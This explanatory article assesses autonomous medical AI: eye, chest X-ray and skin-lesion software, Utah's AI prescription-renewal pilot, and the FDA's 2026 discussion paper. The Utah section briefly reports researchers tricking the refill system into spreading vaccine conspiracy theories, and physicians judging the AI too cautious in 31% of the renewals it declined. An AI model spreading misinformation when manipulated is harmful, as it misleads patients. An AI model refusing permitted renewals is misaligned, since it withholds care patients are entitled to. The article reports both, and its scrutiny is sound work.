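Regulators in the US and Europe already let a few products act alone on narrow tasks. Usually the software can complete only one of two possible outcomes without a clinician. For example, it can tell a patient that nothing is wrong but can't start treatment, or it can renew a prescription but can't make the final decision to refuse one. A clinician handles the other outcome and can catch the software's mistakes there. Nobody is in a position to catch mistakes in the cases the software completes alone, so the evidence on those cases matters most.

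### Diabetic eye disease, 2018

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness but usually has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, and many don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software now sold as LumineticsCore, to check for it in an ordinary doctor's office. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result without an eye doctor looking at the photographs first. The result is a referral to an eye specialist for "more than mild" retinopathy, advice to test again in 12 months, or a notice that the images are too poor to judge.

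The FDA had no similar product to compare it with, so the company ran a prospective trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes for a specialist reading centre to grade. The software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance, and gave a result for 96.1% of participants.

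Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates the software refers 87 of them, along with about 84 people who don't have it. It clears the other 829, of whom 13 have the disease, or about one in 64. A missed case is less dangerous here than in most diseases, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a repeat test a year later gives many of those 13 another chance to be detected.

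The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or over who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the original version worked with one model of camera. Patients with blurred vision or previous laser treatment need to see an eye doctor instead. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

A later trial measured whether patients got examined at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. All of the first group had the examination, compared with 22% of the second. A specialist can catch disease that the software misses, but only in patients who go to the appointment.

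Autonomy also affects who should be liable for a mistake. The American Medical Association's 2019 policy on AI holds that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it, but it does not expect this of developers of software whose output a clinician reviews.

### Chest X-rays that only software reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European class IIb certification for ChestLink, software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it rates the image as very likely to be free of all the 75 or so abnormalities it checks for, and a radiologist reads the rest. At each hospital, the company first runs the software on past images, then has radiologists check its reports of normal X-rays, and only then lets it report alone.

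*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the software on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software wrongly classified ten of the 1,100 abnormal images as normal, and one of those ten showed a critical abnormality. The radiologists' original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal images and 6.5% of the critical ones.

That comparison favours the software, which kept its miss rate low by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, whereas the radiologists had to give an opinion on all of them. The software would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, ten of them incorrectly, or about one in 13. It would also have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their work, though the share should be larger in clinics where most patients are healthy. Using AI to clear normal mammograms involves the same trade-off between saving work and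 missing disease.

Certification lets a company sell software for this use, but other laws can require a person to read the image. In the UK, for example, radiation rules require employers to make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray. The rules assign such tasks to people, so a hospital there can't simply replace the radiologist's report with ChestLink's.

### DERM and the end of the second read

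The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, software that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients urgently referred by a GP for suspected cancer. DERM reports the most serious condition the lesion might be. If that condition is harmless, the service can discharge the patient. If it is cancer or a possible precursor, a dermatologist reviews the case. Children and people with lesions in places the software can't assess also go to a dermatologist.

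In the early NHS deployments, a dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM would have discharged, a step called the second read. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported on two hospitals that saw 14,500 patients between July 2021 and October 2022. Across software versions and sites, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, ranged from 95% to 100%. Its specificity for harmless lesions rose from 41–49% with the older version to 70–73% with the newer one. Between 15% and 31% of cases were eligible for discharge.

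The second read gave the NHS a way to count misses, but it used up the specialist time that the software was supposed to save. As results accumulated, services began to discharge patients on DERM's assessment alone. In 2025 the company announced that DERM had received class III certification under the EU Medical Device Regulation for autonomous use. That year the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for use while services collect more evidence. NICE was concerned that little of the existing evidence came from people with black or brown skin.

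Dropping the second read also makes later misses harder to count. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion after discharging the patient, so a missed melanoma is found only if the patient returns. A service could permanently keep second reads for a random share of cases, which would cost little and give an early warning if a new camera or software version made DERM worse.

The two European certificates also seem inconsistent. Under Rule 11, software belongs in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. A missed melanoma can be fatal, and so can a lung cancer missed on an X-ray that no radiologist reads, yet ChestLink is in the lower class IIb.

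### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient chooses from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system checks for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a clinician.

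State and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. A 2024 state law lets Utah's AI office suspend rules temporarily so that companies can test products under supervision. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state won't enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

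The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample.

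Accounts differ on how long each phase lasts. Healthesystems says the contract requires advance review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic applies those numbers to each group of medicines, and Medical Economics (2026) also gives 250 for each drug class. The difference matters for safety because, if renewals are counted across all medicines, a drug could reach the third phase after only a handful of its own. If 250 renewals pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the 95% upper limit, approximated by dividing three by the number of cases). After 1,250 renewals without one, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or one in 420.

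Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting these second reviews, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI didn't approve the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

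The method behind the 97% figure favors the AI. Only cases that the first physician questioned went to a second, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's dizziness, the physician had no reason to object. In a fairer test, a doctor would interview some of the same patients without having seen the AI's questions.

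Before the launch, Doctronic reported to regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. But urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A patient with a sore throat arrives with a new problem, while the danger in a renewal is often a slow change that the patient hasn't noticed, such as declining kidney function.

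Later figures show that the AI has done little by itself. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic cites. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results, perhaps because the earlier figure left out requests that ended before the AI made a recommendation. If each group of medicines needs 250 reviewed requests, at most nine groups could have reached that number.

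After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, according to state slides.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension in April. The board had learned of the programme only after it went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The state refused to suspend the pilot, pointing out that physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good answer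 for the first phase, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it.

The board's argument also assumes that busy doctors use refills to reassess their patients. Some surely approve them in seconds, and nobody in the dispute has measured how often a doctor's review of a routine refill changes anything. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle argues that delays in getting prescriptions contribute to people going without their medicines, which also causes deaths. A trial could compare patients who renew through the AI with patients who renew through their own doctor, counting missed doses, hospital visits and overdue blood tests in each group.

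Security is a separate worry. *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers tricked the system behind the refill bot into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories. The AI office concluded that its safeguards substantially limit the risk to ordinary users. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has meanwhile added pilots by three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

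### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

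The paper would rate each function on two axes. The first measures how far the software acts by itself, in four steps:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It directs an action, for instance by urging the user to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The second axis measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make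 an instruction less directive.

The FDA borrows its approach to evidence from the way medicine assesses trainee doctors, who are not tested on every patient they might meet. Since a chatbot cannot be tested on every possible conversation either, a developer would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through large sets of test cases. These would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Missing an emergency would count as a failure, and so would sending everyone to hospital.

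The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five methods in order of rigour: tests on past patient data, silent running alongside normal care, tests with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier functions would need more evidence, but Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device classes.

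Whether medical AI may act without case-by-case review depends largely on what the FDA compares it with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports two options, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Software that matched the median clinician would improve on the care many patients now get, since half of clinicians are worse than that, but it could still make errors that a panel would catch. The telemedicine lobby proposes comparing AI with the care available without it, which would set a lower standard where the alternative is a long wait. That lower standard makes sense for a remote clinic but not for a city hospital that uses the same product to replace its doctors.

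The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the software changes. That is true, but monitoring finds a fault only after the software has exposed patients to it. Monitoring also depends on somebody finding out whether the software was right, which takes a long time for a missed cancer and may never happen if the patient stops using the service.

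In its comments on the paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way of managing risk but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead developers to design around the categories. It dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that software may not have, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Such tests seem right for a tool with one job, but they leave out the unexpected questions that patients will ask a general chatbot.

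The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with the FDA's grid. Its more contentious demands, like those of the provider groups, concern who is responsible for errors.

### Does naming a clinician lower the bar?

The evidence behind these products varies more with the legal route than with the danger of an unreviewed mistake.

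| Product | Does a clinician review each case? | Evidence before routine use |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No | Prospective trial in ten clinics, with targets set in advance |
| Most FDA-cleared AI devices | Usually | Often only stored cases, to support similarity to an existing product |
| Non-device decision support | Yes | None that the FDA must review |
| Doctronic in Utah | Only at first | Company comparison on 500 urgent care cases, then physician review of early renewals |

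Naming a clinician as the user tends to reduce the regulatory requirements, though Doctronic is an exception because Utah made the pilot itself the test. In the US, naming a clinician can take decision support out of device law, and it would move software that takes actions down a step in the FDA's new grid. A company with an accurate but imperfect product therefore has a reason to call it an aid to clinicians, even if it expects them to agree with nearly all of its output.

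A lower bar would be fair if the clinician reliably caught the software's errors, and the only direct way to find out is to test the clinician and software together. The eye disease trial tested the software with the staff who would operate it, in the places where they would use it. A comparable test of a reviewed device would include the clinician who reviews its output. The FDA has long asked for a similar test of some image-marking software, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool. But these studies usually report average accuracy, which can rise even if clinicians accept most of the tool's mistakes. The August paper also mentions automation bias, as something to probe when testing how a product communicates.

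Companies have reasonable objections to a general requirement. A study's result would depend on the clinicians in it, their workload and how each hospital presents the output, none of which the company controls after the sale. Errors are also rare in good software, so the study would have to be large, and the company might have to repeat it after a major update. Planting errors would allow a smaller study but make it less realistic. Meanwhile, patients would wait for a product that might be better than what they have.

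One way to limit the burden is to ask whether the software would be safe enough if the clinician accepted every answer. If so, as with a tool whose rare errors do little harm, the review is an extra protection and testing the software alone may suffice. If not, safety depends on the reviewer, and the company should have to show that reviewers catch enough of the software's errors. That requirement would apply to many cancer detectors but few scheduling aids.

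Liu and Liu propose a similar approach for software that takes actions. Each deployment would have a "safety case" linking the software's authority to act to evidence from that setting. That authority would be withheld or suspended if the supporting conditions failed. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could still require a clinician to approve every case, but it would then need evidence that the approval works.
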